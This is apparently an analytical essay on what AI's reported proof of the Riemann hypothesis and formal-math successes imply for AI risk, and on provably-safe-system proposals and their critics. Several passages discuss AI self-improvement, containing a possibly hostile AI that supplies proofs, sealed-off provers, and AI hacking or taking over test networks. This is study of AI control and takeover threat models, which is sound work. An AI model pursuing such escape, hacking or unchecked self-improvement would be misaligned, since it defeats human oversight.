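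A forecast by Daniel Litt tests the idea of one general ability more directly. He said on Epoch AI's podcast in January 2026 that there was nothing special about mathematics. As in every other field, he said, the main obstacle to good research was that AI could not do tasks that take a person six months. He said he would not be surprised to see high-quality mathematics from AI once it could do software tasks of that length.

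Litt conceded his bet about research papers in August, when the longest measured software horizon was still far short of six months. This is some of the best evidence that AI progress in mathematics got ahead of progress in general long-term work.

However, it may be less of an exception than it looks. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a team could split them up. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem divided their work in much the same way, since each could prove one statement while assuming others. Mathematics may be easier to divide than most six-month projects.

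### The Riemann proof as a warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which is below weapons grade, though the same process might soon reach it.

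Yudkowsky also thought this proof was better evidence than AI's earlier successes. When AI solves a few famous problems out of hundreds, those problems may just happen to suit it. People had singled out the Riemann hypothesis in advance. For example, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it.

The argument is sound within its limits, but the Riemann hypothesis was not the only problem people had named. Häggström remembered a 2019 essay as using the hypothesis as an example of what a far stronger AI might do, but when he looked it up, the example was P versus NP, which is still open. Williams recalls a famous early example from 2014, in which Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turned the solar system into computing hardware to prove the hypothesis. The danger in that story comes from an AI pursuing a harmless goal without limits,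 so it doesn't depend on how hard the problem is.

Häggström draws a similar conclusion to Yudkowsky's. He argues that mathematics, programming and cybersecurity, the fields in which AI improved most over the past year, require many of the same abilities as AI research. He thinks that within months AI may be good enough at AI research to start a cycle in which each generation builds a better one.

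One reply is that a problem AI solved sooner than expected may have been easier than expected. Häggström reports that Nate Soares accepted this, but wrote that if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than people thought, it may be time to worry that finding radically more efficient AI algorithms is also easier than people think.

Soares's answer is a good one if the two estimates have the same cause, and they may. Forecasters tend to judge how hard a task is for machines by how hard it is for people, which could mislead them about AI research too. But his answer gives no reason to think the error is equally large there. A computer can check a finished proof with fairly little computation, while testing a new training method means training models with it. The public models in Epoch AI's October test were poor at inventing training methods, but Alpöge used an unreleased model, so the test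 doesn't show what the best AI can do.

Some of the alarm also depends on how surprising the proof was. Metaculus's forecast of 2035 suggests about 7 bits of surprise. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that someone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2026, which corresponds to 3.3 bits. Their question was more likely to resolve yes because it covered all the remaining problems, but some people who followed the field closely did not consider such an event nearly impossible.

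Williams is undecided. The intelligence needed to settle the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, in which case AI could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. In January, Cotra also expected that planning a wedding would remain too hard for AI in 2026.

Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees with Yudkowsky that AI will soon make similar leaps in AI research, but thinks the proof should not make people more pessimistic. In his view, AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the real world, which he calls a "lucky ordering". Companies were trying to develop both skills, so they deserve no credit for the order. He hopes that an AI able to work through 175,000 files of Lean code could do the same kind of work on understanding how AI models work internally,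 before AI can cause much harm on its own.

A commenter asked what Snider meant by "broad real-world autonomy" and how research differed from it, apart from not needing a robot. Snider's post makes this hard to answer, because he also praises Claude for being reliable enough to leave unsupervised on a computer for weeks. An AI that can do that already has much of the autonomy he says has not arrived. By then, AI had also matched the virologists and taken over its first test network, so the order in which skills arrived was lucky for some dangers at most.

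Another commenter objected that the proof is good news for safety only if making AI safe is about as hard as proving the Riemann hypothesis. If it is much harder, or if lasting safety is impossible, an AI that can prove theorems would speed up the development of more powerful AI long before it made that AI safe.

### What the advocates of proof expected

The people who want mathematical guarantees for AI did expect machines to become good at proof. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, wrote that AI did not yet have all the abilities their plan required but that trends suggested it soon would. They wanted software that carries a proof of its own good behavior, and hardware that refuses to run anything else. Building such software takes four steps:

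1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge it needs.
2. Write a specification of what it must and must not do.
3. Write code that meets the specification.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

They thought AI was already better than people at discovery for many tasks, and wanted people to keep control of the specification, with AI's help. They considered writing the code and proving it correct the "really hard" steps. They gave no date, so nobody can score the forecast in bits, but AI made great progress on both steps within about three years.

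Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a full system for translating mathematics into formal language and proving it might be possible "in the coming years". They also thought developers might be able to automate much of the work of verification with AI that was still below the fourth level of Anthropic's safety scale, which they described as roughly human-level intelligence and above.

Their example is an AI that can only send statements to a proof checker and add to a library of proved facts. It would study only mathematics and computer science, so it would know little about people or the outside world and have few ways to gain power. AI companies have mostly used general-purpose models instead, as Anthropic did for Fermat's Last Theorem and OpenAI did for the unit-distance conjecture. Such models can also write software and, in some cases, hack. A sealed-off prover might have worked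 too, but skill at proof did not arrive separately from other skills, as it would have in their example.

This matters less than it might seem, because nobody needs to trust the AI that writes a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that even a hostile AI cannot prove a false statement, and that checking a proof takes little computation. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write a checker themselves in a few hundred lines of code. A dangerous AI could therefore still supply useful proofs, as long as people kept it contained and had time to use the proofs.

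### Are proofs the hard part?

Critics think these plans have a bigger problem than finding proofs. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the hard parts are describing the world mathematically and specifying what counts as harm. He accepted that AI would probably get better at proving theorems, so the successes of 2026 don't weaken his argument.

Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool to show that its software would not fail because of certain bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

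Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a machine will never make harmful DNA would require predicting what a new virus does to a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the plan requires something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

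Dickson also saw no sign that AI would soon build the necessary models of physics and biology. He thought that major help would come only with superintelligence, if at all, and that by then it would be too late.

A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that he had attacked a much stronger proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues make. Their proposal does not require simulating a human body. Their nearer-term examples include a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in certain places. These need a far simpler model of the world. Dickson still has a partial answer, since a proof about a machine's design doesn't show that the physical machine matches the design.

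Dalrymple and colleagues had already considered the objection that the world is too complex to model, and answered that a guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety over n steps should be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 1,000 steps, the guarantee is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The formula makes the assumption explicit, but someone still has to justify the value of ε, which would be very hard for a model of human society.

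Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must be able to predict the world well, so people should be able to build a sufficiently accurate world model too. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that such models are impossible, but it does not help much with the question of which will come first, because it suggests that good world models will become possible at about the same time as dangerous AI. Dalrymple and colleagues also want models that people can inspect, and the AI's predictions might be in a network that nobody can interpret.

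On specifications, they expect AI to help by proposing definitions, criticizing them and finding cases where two of them disagree. This is plausible, but none of the mathematics milestones tests it. In most of them, people had already stated the problem exactly. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did require new definitions, which AI wrote. But mathematicians already agreed on what those definitions should mean, while people have no similar agreement about "harm".

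Dalrymple and colleagues were unsure when dangerous skills would arrive, so they recommended working on tests that need few resources and on ambitious proofs at the same time, to have some protection ready at every stage. One of their examples is replacing existing software with versions proven correct, which would leave hackers fewer bugs to exploit. Anthropic's 123 libraries are a modest step toward this. They came six months after AI first took over a test network, and they cover a tiny share of the software that attackers can target.
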